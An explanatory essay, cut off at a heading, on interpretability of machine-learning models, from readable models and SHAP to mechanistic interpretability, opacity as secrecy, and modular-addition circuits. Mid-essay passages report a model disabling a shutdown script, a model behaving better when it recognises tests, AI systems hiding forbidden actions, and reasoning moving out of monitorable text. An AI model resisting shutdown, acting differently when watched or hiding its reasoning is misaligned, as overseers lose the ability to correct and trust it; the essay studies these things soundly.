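The best-known argument for readable models comes from a study of pneumonia. Researchers wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others more cheaply. A neural network predicted well on the test set. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk about the project, describes a less accurate model made of rules and trained on the same data. This model learned the surprising rule that a history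 of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

The doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia patients that asthmatics usually went straight into hospital, often into intensive care. This treatment worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept their death rate low. Further testing on the same hospitals' records would not have revealed the danger, because asthmatics in those records did die less often.

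Caruana (2017), a Microsoft researcher who has made this case widely known, concluded that the neural network had probably learned the asthma rule too. The researchers could have tried to remove it, but he asked what other bad patterns the network might contain that the rule-based model had missed. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) reports that a readable model also linked chest pain, heart disease and an obstructed airway to lower risk. He thinks that an insurer could use that model as it is, because insurers want to know how patients fare under existing treatment, but that it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

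The readable model still learned the rule, but doctors could see the rule and objected because it contradicted something they already knew. They might well have approved a false rule that sounded plausible.

The case is also awkward for Rudin's claim about accuracy, since the model that exposed the problem was the less accurate one. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) wrote that readable models such as single decision trees are often significantly less accurate. Rudin would answer that such comparisons tend to use old methods like CART. That is a fair reply about trees, and Caruana himself favours additive models, which Rudin also recommends.

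### Explanations added afterwards

Many companies would rather keep an accurate black-box model and add a post-hoc explanation. Two popular methods for this, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a particular output.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the black box on all of them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the closest copies most. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They describe the black box only near that case, so they may be a poor guide to how it responds to larger changes.

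SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing winnings among players. It starts from a comparison case, or an average over many, and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time. It records how much the output changes at each switch, then averages those changes over every order in which the switches could happen. Suppose a lender approves only people who have a high income and live in the north, and an approved applicant is compared with someone who meets neither condition. If income is switched first, the decision changes only when location is switched. In the other order, it changes only when income is switched. Each input therefore gets half the credit.

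If the lender instead approves anyone who has a high income or lives in the north, whichever input is switched first is enough to secure the loan, so each again gets half. The two explanations are identical, but the applicant would lose the loan by moving south only under the first policy.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of failure is general. The result covers every method that meets two conditions. The credits must add up to the difference between this output and the average output for the comparison cases, and where a model only adds up separate effects, each input's credit must depend on its own effect alone. SHAP meets both. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, someone who sees only the credits cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing about whether raising an input would raise the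 output, or whether changing it would matter at all. This is a worst-case result and does not apply to simple linear models, but the paper also reports failures on eight standard datasets. Its remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model many times on altered cases, so the paper is evidence against SHAP but not for readable models.

Explanations of image classifiers have similar problems. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that affected the output. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and found that some methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps could not have depended much on what the network had learned. Other methods passed the test. Rudin adds that even an accurate map does not show how the network used the highlighted parts. In her example, a picture's map of the evidence for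 a husky looks almost the same as its map of the evidence for a flute.

Her more general argument is that an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the black box, people could use the explanation instead. This argument works against simplified copies of a whole model. But a statement about one case, such as "the bank refuses everyone with an income this low", can be true even if nobody understands the rest of the model.

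A simplified copy can also match a model's outputs while relying on different information. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, and took this as evidence that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in such data, so a copy could use race to imitate a model that does not use it.

Another problem is the Rashomon effect, in which many models do equally well at the same task. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) examines this effect in systems that interpret traffic scenes. If the models rely on different inputs, a correct explanation of one may be false of another. People easily mistake an explanation of a model for a description of the world.

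### Objections and replies

Readers of interpretable models can make the same mistake. Someone who studied only the additive model of the FICO data would conclude that it hardly matters how much of their credit people use, though other good models give it a lot of weight. Rudin replies that a model made for prediction need not show causes, and that researchers who want to know whether a fact matters should look at its role across many good models. She also notes that being able to read a model may lead people to distrust it, which she considers an advantage. Whether people make better decisions with a readable model is a separate question.

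*No silver bullet* objects that reading even a short tree or list doesn't give a good explanation. For a man of 30 with five earlier offences, the explanation read off the Broward County list is that he is not aged 18 to 20, is not aged 21 to 23 with two or three offences, and has more than three offences. Only the last part is needed, since the list predicts arrest for anyone with more than three offences. In a long list, much of what people read off may be redundant in this way. The article proposes computing a correct reason from which nothing more can be removed, which a program can do quickly for trees and lists.

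Nobody can keep hundreds of rules in mind, but Rudin argues that nobody may need to. If a bank has to justify only its refusals, it can use a large set of conditions, each enough for a refusal, and show each applicant the one that applied. That gives the applicant a true reason. But an applicant who fixes that problem may then be refused under another condition, and a regulator who wants to know how the bank treats people in general must still read hundreds of rules.

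Rudin's position is harder to defend for images, sound and text, because a single pixel means nothing to a reader. She and her colleagues have built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures. The output is a weighted sum of these similarities, so a user can see that the network chose clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resembled those of known sparrows. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were based on. The comparison is part of the computation, so it explains the result better than a saliency map does. But the network still measures similarity with layers of learned weights, and the user cannot read why it treats two heads as alike. In her 2025 essay, Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate vision and language, which she attributes to a lack of noise, since a picture of a chair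 always shows a chair. Her claim that simple models do as well as complex ones applies to noisy problems whose inputs already mean something to people.

Some critics expect readable models to fall short in medicine too. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that they cannot solve many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever gives the best results on average. *Stop comparing spells*, which defends readable methods in medicine, describes two hypothetical models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five measurements that doctors understand and catches 75% of cases, while the other uses hundreds of variables and catches 85%. Among 1,000 patients about to suffer an arrest, the opaque model would catch 100 more, though a hospital would also need to know how many false alarms each model raises. The article replies that such gaps often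 reflect too little effort on the readable model, which may be true but does not help a hospital that has to choose today.

Rudin's own policy proposal would let the hospital use the opaque model. She suggests banning black boxes for certain serious decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, she suggests requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The stronger rule would be difficult to enforce, because a company's failure to find a good readable model does not prove that none exists, but the weaker rule would at least make companies look for one.

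## The case for taking trained networks apart

Rudin's remedy helps least with language models, the large networks behind chatbots, because nobody has a readable model that does the same work. Companies build and sell language models anyway. Researchers who want to take trained networks apart expect this to continue, so they try to work out what the networks have learned by studying their weights and activations. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." The claim that development can't be stopped suits his business interests, but the case for the research doesn't depend on it, since the networks already in use would still need explaining if all development stopped.

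### Grown more than built

Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others, was among the first to attempt a systematic account of everything a network does. He likes to say that these systems are grown more than built. The Catholic Herald's *The machine in the garden* (2026) reports his comparison to a garden trellis, in which engineers put up the structure and something then grows along it.

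A network is much easier to study than a plant. Researchers can record every number inside it, change any of them and run it again on the same input. The essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) compares the present with the early days of steam, when people knew engines worked long before thermodynamics explained how. Defenders of black boxes could cite the same history, since the engines were useful before anyone could explain them.

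Amodei's main argument concerns deception. He thinks testing a model to find out whether it deceives people is like asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. The answer may be informative, but it is unreliable. One invented borrower was enough to tell the lender's two rules apart, but it is harder to tell an honest model this way from one that is honest only when its input looks like a test, because every invented case is itself a test.

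He also has more ordinary reasons for wanting to see inside models. Companies try to stop their models from giving out dangerous information, but users find wordings that get round the safeguards, and the only way to discover such a wording now is to try it. If researchers could see what information a model contains and what makes it release that information, they might block whole classes of these wordings at once. The law requires mortgage lenders to explain their decisions, so they can't use opaque models. Biologists have networks that predict DNA and protein sequences well, but they learn little about biology from them.

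In April 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions, and he thought such evidence was most likely to be found inside a model. His account is now partly out of date. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, lists cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and organisations, and attempts by such systems to cover up forbidden actions. People learned of these incidents without examining a model's internals. Investigators now want to know why they happened, and Lindsey thinks the answer often depends on what the model was computing when it acted.

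### A complete account and a useful tool

Researchers who work on the inside of networks have pursued two aims, which need different evidence of success.

The older aim is to explain a network completely. Lindsey describes this as splitting the network into parts people can interpret, then explaining how those parts interact to produce behaviour. Early work on image networks made this look possible. Amodei gives the example of a neuron that detects cars by combining the output of neurons that detect wheels, which have to be below the car, with other visual signals. If every part were like this, researchers could draw something close to a wiring diagram of the whole network.

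Researchers found that most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed activations into cleaner components. They commonly judged it by how accurately these components could rebuild the original activations.

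The other aim is to make tools that help with a particular task, even if most of the network remains a mystery. A linear probe is the simplest. Suppose that a network has three neurons and that, averaged over many texts about cats, their activations are 0.8, 0 and 0.35. (A real network has thousands, and *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) uses these three numbers as a toy example.) A probe can use them as weights:

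cat score = 0.8 × h₁ + 0 × h₂ + 0.35 × h₃

where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the activations for a new text. Activations of 1, 0.2 and 0.4 score 0.94, which suggests cats, while 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 score only 0.115. Researchers can also add a multiple of those three numbers to the activations while the network runs, or subtract one, and see how the output changes. This is called steering.

The example also shows how such a tool can fail. If engineers penalised high cat scores during training, the network could start carrying the same information in its second neuron, which the probe multiplies by zero. The score would fall, but the network would still process cats as before. Amodei recommends treating readings from inside a model like a hidden exam. Developers should be very hesitant to train on them directly, and should not consult them too often while adjusting the training, or they will lose their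 independent check.

### The turn towards tasks

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. The researchers had learned to reduce the reconstruction error, but they could not say how small it needed to be or what a smaller error would let anyone do.

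The team now starts with a concrete goal for future systems and chooses a task on present models to stand in for it. For example, one group trains a hidden goal into a model, and a second group, which doesn't know the goal, tries to find it. The team first tries the methods that take the least effort and develops new ones only when those fail. It also limits open-ended exploration, ideally to two weeks. The team acknowledges that a stand-in task can mislead. A lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions would do well on a test full of them but miss a model that deceives more carefully.

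When Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour in the company's standard tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and they had a very incomplete understanding of the rest of the network.

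Google DeepMind gives several reasons to think a complete account is still far off. Methods such as sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment does not cleanly show what the disabled part did. Models also now work through long tasks using outside tools, with some randomness at each step, so even a perfect account of one step would leave much of their behaviour unexplained. The team does not say a complete account is impossible, and calls it one bet among several.

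In the online discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic replied that nobody could have planned the great discoveries this way, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. Another participant answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The disagreement is partly about time. Google DeepMind wants results within about ten years and gives particular weight to the chance that very powerful AI arrives in two to five, which leaves little time for discoveries like Darwin's. Someone who expects very powerful AI to take several decades has less reason to hurry.

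If researchers judge methods by how well they work on tasks, they may not need to open the network. The same team investigated why Google's Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, without looking at its activations, and found that it had conflicting instructions to finish some maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied. The team no longer believes that methods which look inside are inherently more rigorous. Its position is now quite close to that of the defenders of black boxes, though it still uses internal evidence where that helps.

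Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully, which has proven difficult. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey mostly agrees with Nanda's team, though according to Google DeepMind he finds concrete tasks more useful for checking an insight at the end than for guiding the search for one.

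One of his reasons is that written reasoning, which the Gemini investigators relied on, is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning in activations alone, people who read only the text will miss more of it.

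Lindsey thinks that translating activations into text is proving tractable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to do it, with two copies of the model under study. One copy, V, receives a set of activations, h, and writes a description. The other, R, receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training adjusts both copies to reduce

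the distance between h and R(V(h))

so V has to put into words whatever R needs. Nothing in this procedure explicitly rewards descriptions for being true or even readable. A false sentence that helped R would be as good as a true one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training, and they used other methods to check important findings. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools of this kind, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

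The complete account still has supporters. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that most neurons make sense if people study them directly with better tools. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports Nanda's reservation that a neuron for detecting pointed objects could also be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The example is deliberately silly, but it shows how a correct description of every neuron could still leave out what they do in combination.

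### Is there a short account to find?

The deepest objection is that no amount of progress may deliver what people hope for. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, say that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour, and they blame a flawed assumption underlying the field. A complex system may have no explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind, in which case better tools would only produce longer explanations.

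A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each takes 16 billion bits to write down. A thousand-page book, at 2,000 characters a page and 8 bits a character, takes 16 million. There are vastly more possible networks than possible books of that length, so almost no network can be described exactly in one. But nearly all possible networks are useless noise. Training selects very unusual ones, and nobody needs a description that is exact to the last weight. A trained network may therefore have a short account, though this is not guaranteed.

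*The limited upside of interpretability* describes a related difficulty with prediction. An AI system's behavior depends on its surroundings as well as its weights, and the most efficient way to find out what a complex system will do in some environment may be to run it there. According to the essay, coarser descriptions still have a realistic chance of producing sound predictions, and people rely on roughly this kind of description to predict each other.

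Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the opposite assumption, that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. They want accounts that trace causes through the network and that an experiment could prove false. The assumption has some merit, because a network that does well on new cases must have picked up regularities, and a regularity is shorter than the list of cases it covers. But a network might contain millions of these short regularities, too many for anyone to hold in mind.

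The better reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott is that a partial account of a network can be useful even if a complete one is out of reach. Doctors could see that the rule about asthma and pneumonia was dangerous without understanding every other rule. A partial account of a language model could expose a particular fault in the same way.

Interpretability is much less useful for showing that a model has no faults than for finding them. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". (Misalignment means that a system pursues something its makers did not intend.) If one model in five has a hidden fault, and a tool raises the alarm for 60% of faulty models and 5% of sound ones, then an alarm raises the chance of a fault from 20% to 75%. If the tool raises no alarm, the chance falls only to about 10%.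 Calculating even that drop requires knowing the 60% detection rate, which researchers can measure for faults they planted themselves but not for faults that nobody has thought of.

### What would change their minds

Hendrycks and Hiscott should reconsider if someone wrote an account of a large model that a person could read and use to predict, without running the model, how it would behave in unfamiliar situations. A diagram that people could draw only after seeing the behaviour would not be enough. Google DeepMind sets a different test for a complete account. It would welcome even a very complicated method if it verifiably worked on an important task where simple methods had failed, but it would not be impressed by a further reduction in reconstruction error.

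People who hope for a complete account ought to lose confidence if they could describe nearly every neuron and still not predict what the network does. The makers of partial tools ought to lose confidence if, after years of work, they had found only planted faults or faults that anyone could have found more easily by reading the output. Their methods could also stop working on much more capable systems. Henry points out that current tools rely on regularities that may not hold there, such as concepts corresponding to directions, as in the cat example.

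In April 2025, Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

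## The case that opacity is mostly secrecy and choice

Someone who read every weight in a network would still not learn why an agency decided to use it, why the agency picked those training records, or how many mistakes its managers were prepared to accept. Some critics think most complaints about automated decisions concern choices like these, which people made and could have written down. In their view, anyone who calls such a system inscrutable is usually making excuses for the people behind it.

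### Secrets and excuses

In *The Black Box Society*, the American law professor Pasquale (2015) describes several ways that credit scorers, search engines and banks keep information from outsiders. They lock it away, and they use laws or contracts to silence the people who know it. When that fails, they bury it, for instance by answering an investigator's request with 30 million pages.

He uses "opacity" to mean "remediable incomprehensibility", which excludes whatever nobody could find out. This makes his case look stronger than it is, because opacity in this sense is remediable by definition. How much of a given system's obscurity is remediable remains an open question. His examples were mostly formulas devised by teams of engineers, so somebody inside the firm could presumably have explained a good deal.

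Pasquale's comparison with cars is more useful. Most drivers don't understand their engines, but they can tell whether the car gets them where they are going. People with a bad credit score can't judge the scoring this way, because the scoring firm holds the records that would show whether its scores are right. This is also a problem for defenders of black boxes, since a track record that only the owner can see gives nobody else a reason to trust them.

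Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, makes a more ambitious argument. Kroll, a computer scientist, thinks it is a category error to call a system inscrutable, because the criticism belongs to the people who designed and used it. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. People build or buy a system for a purpose, and at some point they decide that it is good enough for that purpose.
2. They can record what they required of it, which alternatives they rejected and how they checked that it worked.
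3. So there is always something to examine and somebody to answer for it, even if nobody can follow the calculations.

Kroll would call it malpractice if the people in charge had no good reason to think the system adequate. He gives the example of a lender's program that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers because they tend to have higher incomes. Clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, so a competent review would reject the model. He concedes that many organisations document their design work badly, and that the people who need the documents generally can't get them.

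The argument shows that somebody is responsible for the system without showing that anybody understands it. An agency is to blame for buying an unreadable network, but the network remains unreadable. Kroll also points to aviation, where very complex systems have strong safety guarantees. Engineers there can state requirements in advance, such as that a pilot's control must always move the right part of the wing. Developers often train a system because nobody can write down such a requirement for the task, as with finding fraudulent claims.

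In a 2026 article in the journal AI & Society, Justin Grandinetti objects to the black box metaphor. According to OwnYourAI's *Beyond black boxes and the AI sublime*, a summary by a firm that sells custom AI systems, he wants to resist pressure from large technology companies to leave AI to the experts. He therefore reads the code of two common kinds of model, decision trees and linear regression, which is a weighted sum like the lender's score. In one example, ice cream sales and murder rates have a correlation of 0.924, though hot weather could account for both. Someone who reads the code can see that the method only fits a line and does not test for a cause, but they still have to think of the weather themselves. These models are also among the easiest to read, so the exercise shows little about large networks.

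The image of software as opaque may benefit some people. Lo (2022), in *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning*, describes the worry that people in power can use a model's opacity to justify a biased result. *When the black box problem becomes the default message*, an online essay, reports a similar argument that AI companies blur the distinction between what nobody can know and what they could find out with enough money and attention. It also lists information the companies have but don't publish, such as internal monitoring logs and the results of some safety tests.

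### A benefit-fraud score

Imagine a welfare agency that pays benefits to 100,000 people and buys a program to give each of them a fraud score. The program is a large network that nobody can read. The agency's files could still answer these questions:

| Question | Answer in the files |
|---|---|
| Who set the target? | The head of the fraud unit, who counted as fraud every past case that ended in an order to repay |
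| Which records did the developers use? | 20,000 past investigations, most of them from three districts |
| What error did the agency tolerate? | Managers chose a cut-off that flags 2,000 people, about 1,400 of them wrongly |
| Who acts on the score? | A clerk, who stops payments before anyone investigates |

Each answer gives a claimant or a journalist something to dispute. Agencies also order repayment after honest mistakes on a form, so this program has learned to flag people who make mistakes as well as people who cheat. Most of the records come from three districts, so the developers had little evidence about claimants elsewhere.

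Choosing the cut-off requires a judgement that no fact about the network could settle. Suppose that 1,000 of the claimants are cheating. The present cut-off catches 600 of them, misses 400 and flags 1,400 honest people. A stricter one might flag only 700 people, half of them cheats, which would spare 1,050 honest people but let another 250 cheats through. Somebody has to decide which is better. The agency also can't estimate how many cheats it misses unless it investigates a random sample of people with low scores, and somebody decides whether to pay for that. The clerk's instructions matter just as much, because the same score with the same errors would do far less harm if the clerk had to look into a case before stopping the money.

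In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, Oxford law professor Cofone recommends asking such questions before an agency signs a contract. He would first count how many people in each group a system approves or refuses, and then ask how its mistakes are distributed across the groups. He would also have buyers specify in the contract what the system should predict, because predicting what patients will cost is different from predicting what care they need.

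### The reasons given for secrecy

Organisations that refuse to answer usually cite trade secrets, security, privacy or the danger that people will game the system. Cofone tests these claims by asking what a particular disclosure would damage. He argues that calling a system proprietary doesn't answer a question about its error rates.

A rival might copy a vendor's list of inputs or its weights, but it couldn't build anything from learning that 1,400 of 2,000 flags are wrong. Cofone accepts that trade secrets often deserve protection in competitive consumer markets. But many of the systems that affect people's lives are supplied under public contracts, which can pay the vendor's development costs directly. A vendor that sells the same product to many agencies could still be harmed if its code leaked, so Cofone would let independent auditors read the code under a confidentiality agreement.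 Pasquale adds that firms can keep such information exclusive only because the state will punish people who leak it. That protection gives the public some claim to set the terms of secrecy.

Pasquale agrees that terrorists should not know exactly what signs security officers look for, but this hardly justifies hiding how often the officers are wrong. Whether to tell people that they are on a watch list is a harder question, since telling them would alert real terrorists as well as innocent travellers.

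Privacy is a strong reason to withhold the training records themselves, even with the names removed. Müller points out that a person's nationality usually reveals little, but can identify somebody if it is rare in the data. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to identify people in databases that the owners thought were safe to release. The agency can still say that it used 20,000 investigations, mostly from three districts. But it has to be careful with small groups, because if a district has only one Icelandic claimant, the error rate for Icelanders there describes that person alone.

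Gaming means getting a better score without deserving one. Whether a claimant can do this depends on the input:

| Input to the fraud score | Can a claimant game it? |
|---|---|
| Age or past convictions | No. The claimant can't change them, and the agency can check them |
| Wages reported by an employer | Not without the employer's help |
| Home address | Seldom. Moving usually costs more than a better score is worth |
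| Reporting changes of income on time | No. A claimant who starts doing this is doing what the agency wants |
| Time of day at which the claim arrives | Yes. It is easy to change and has nothing to do with honesty |

People can game a system only if it uses an input they can easily change or misreport without becoming more deserving. Cofone thinks these conditions rarely hold together. That is plausible for credit, where years of prompt payment make someone a better risk, but less plausible for fraud detection. An agency might look for several claims paid into one bank account, and a gang that learned of this check would open more accounts. The agency therefore has good reason to keep the check from the public, but not from an auditor.

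Claimants cannot alter the target, the choice of training records or the error rates, so publishing them carries little risk of gaming. Publishing the whole program is much riskier, because a dishonest claimant with a copy could test thousands of versions of a claim and submit the one with the lowest score.

### What publication would leave unexplained

The weights are therefore dangerous to publish, and most readers would learn very little from them. The second point is the main objection to the view that opacity is mostly secrecy. Companies have published the weights of many language models, but publication has not made the weights easier to read. If the welfare agency published its code and weights, a claimant would have a training program and a very long list of numbers, and secrecy would not explain whatever remained obscure.

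Kroll accepts much of this. He writes that disclosing code or data is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a system, and asks instead for a record of the whole design process. He also has little confidence in explanations of single decisions, because a system that can explain its right answers will also produce explanations for its wrong ones, and people tend to believe machines.

His side can also reply that most disputes over a decision are about the target and the data. Müller observes that people who ask why a bank refused them a credit card want to know what would justify the refusal, as well as what caused it. A claimant who lost her payments because the agency counts honest mistakes as fraud already has a good complaint, and inspecting the weights would add little to it.

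This reply is right about many cases, but neither Kroll nor Cofone counts disputes to show that it is right about most. The pneumonia study is a case against it. The researchers knew that they were predicting deaths and which hospital records they had used, yet the danger to asthmatics came to light when a readable model displayed the rule. Kroll could say that a careful reviewer of the data would have asked how hospitals treated each group of patients, but that question is much easier to think of after seeing the rule.

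Documents also only partly explain the lender's program. A reviewer could see from the records of the six borrowers that it might be using either income or postcode, but couldn't tell which.

Disclosure can also fail because there is too much to read. Pasquale reports that financiers responded to transparency rules by making their transactions more complicated. He wants regulators to limit complexity that brings no substantial gain in efficiency, and suggests that perhaps they should not allow deals that are too complex to explain to outsiders. Applied to fraud scores, his proposal comes close to Rudin's demand for readable models.

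### What even the experts cannot know

If the agency's own experts cannot say how the network reaches its scores, Müller would call that standard opacity. It barely weakens the case for disclosure, because the agency can still document its target, its records and its errors. What he calls deep opacity mainly concerns what a body of data might reveal. The agency can list every record it holds, but not everything somebody might infer from them, because that depends on methods nobody has invented yet and on other data that somebody may combine with the records.

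This weakens Kroll's position, since even a perfect account of the design would be incomplete. It also undermines two assurances that agencies like to give. They can't properly say that claimants gave informed consent to uses nobody could foresee, or guarantee that records without names will stay anonymous. But it doesn't excuse the agency, which chose to collect and keep the records.

Müller also describes a way to collect data that avoids part of the problem. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 claimants whether they have undeclared income. Each claimant tosses a coin in private, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and otherwise says yes or no at random. If 300 say yes, about 250 of them come from the 500 or so who answered at random, and the other 50 come from the 500 or so who answered truthfully. This means about 10% of claimants have undeclared income, but the chance that any one person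 who said yes has it is only 25%.

That one answer can never multiply the odds by more than three, whatever else an investigator knows or later discovers. So experts can sometimes put a firm limit on what anyone can learn from data, even with methods that don't exist yet. But the researchers have to choose this design before they ask the question, and an agency that has already given exact records to a vendor can't add the same protection later.

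## Can a learned rule be written out? Evidence from small systems

People who want to understand networks by taking them apart disagree with skeptics about whether a learned rule can be described briefly enough to read. Large models are a bad place to start testing this, because nobody knows what the description should look like. Nobody disputes the right answers in a chess endgame or a sum, so researchers can check a proposed rule against them.

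### Correct trees that chess players could not follow

In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ross Quinlan wrote ID3, a program that learns decision trees from examples, in response to a chess problem set by Donald Michie, a pioneer of artificial intelligence at Edinburgh. Quinlan's *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986) lists deciding whether a chess position is won, lost or drawn as a typical task for such methods, beside medical diagnosis and forecasting thunderstorms. ID3 repeatedly picks the question that most reduces uncertainty about the answer. If a share p of a group of positions are wins and the rest are losses, the uncertainty in bits is

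−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Eight positions with four wins have an uncertainty of 1 bit. A question that divides them into two groups of four, with three wins in one group and one in the other, leaves 0.81 bits. A question that puts all the wins in one group and all the losses in the other leaves no uncertainty, so ID3 would select that question.

Michie's problem concerned chess endings with a king and rook against a king and knight. Michie (1982) wrote that chess masters recognise the relevant patterns easily, but that programming them by hand is effectively impossible. ID3 produced trees that classified the positions correctly, but *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) recounts that the trees were so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them.

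Michie wanted machines to produce rules that fit what he called the human window, meaning rules that a person can both remember and apply mentally. A table of every game position is too large to memorise, and a long search through possible moves is too much to do in one's head.

Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie, developed structured induction, a method for producing such rules. A chess expert divided the problem into a few sub-problems that players would recognise, and divided those again where necessary. ID3 then learned a small tree for each. Shapiro tried the method on the ending of king and pawn against king, and on a harder one in which White's pawn is one step from becoming a queen and Black has a rook.

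A simplified example shows why the division helps. White wins if any of three plans works, and each plan needs three facts to be true. A single tree that checks the plans in turn has to repeat the questions about later plans at every point where an earlier plan can fail, so it needs 3 questions for the last plan, 12 for the last two and 39 for all three. A separate tree for each plan and a fourth to combine their results need only 12 questions in total, three in each tree. This divided version gives the same answers as the single tree, and a player could learn it.

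This readability took a good deal of human labour, since an expert had to find and name the sub-problems. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, looked for ways to automate the work, including for subjects in which an expert can't supply the names because people have no effective concepts of their own.

### Addition on a circle

The best-understood neural network does addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. For example, 50 plus 80 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113.

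Neel Nanda worked out how a network does this before he joined Google DeepMind, where his team later gave up on complete reverse-engineering. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network, which had more than 200,000 weights, soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this grokking.

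The network turned out to treat numbers as angles. Choose a whole number k, called a frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give the position of a point on a circle, and does the same for b. Its middle layers then combine the two using a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar rule gives sin(w(a + b)). For every possible answer c, the last layer computes

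cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. With a = 50, b = 80 and c = 17, a + b − c is 113, so the angle is 2πk, or exactly k turns, and the cosine is 1 for every frequency. Any other c from 0 to 112 gives a cosine less than 1.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. This network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table adds the five cosines with equal weight, which is a slight simplification.

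| Possible answer c | a + b − c | Cosine for k = 14 | Sum of all five cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 113 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 121 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 18 | 112 | 0.712 | −1.97 |

With only the frequency k = 14, the network could barely distinguish 17 from 9. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a higher frequency produces sharper peaks but more of them. The peaks for different frequencies all coincide only at the right answer.

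A formula can fit a network's outputs without describing how the network works, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made its error much larger, while removing all the other frequencies reduced the error by 70%. They replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with values from simple trigonometric formulas, and accuracy did not change. When they removed from that layer's output the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, the error rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers an equal chance.

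This is strong evidence, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result. But Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that analyzing one very small network took a great deal of manual work.

### Different methods for the same sums

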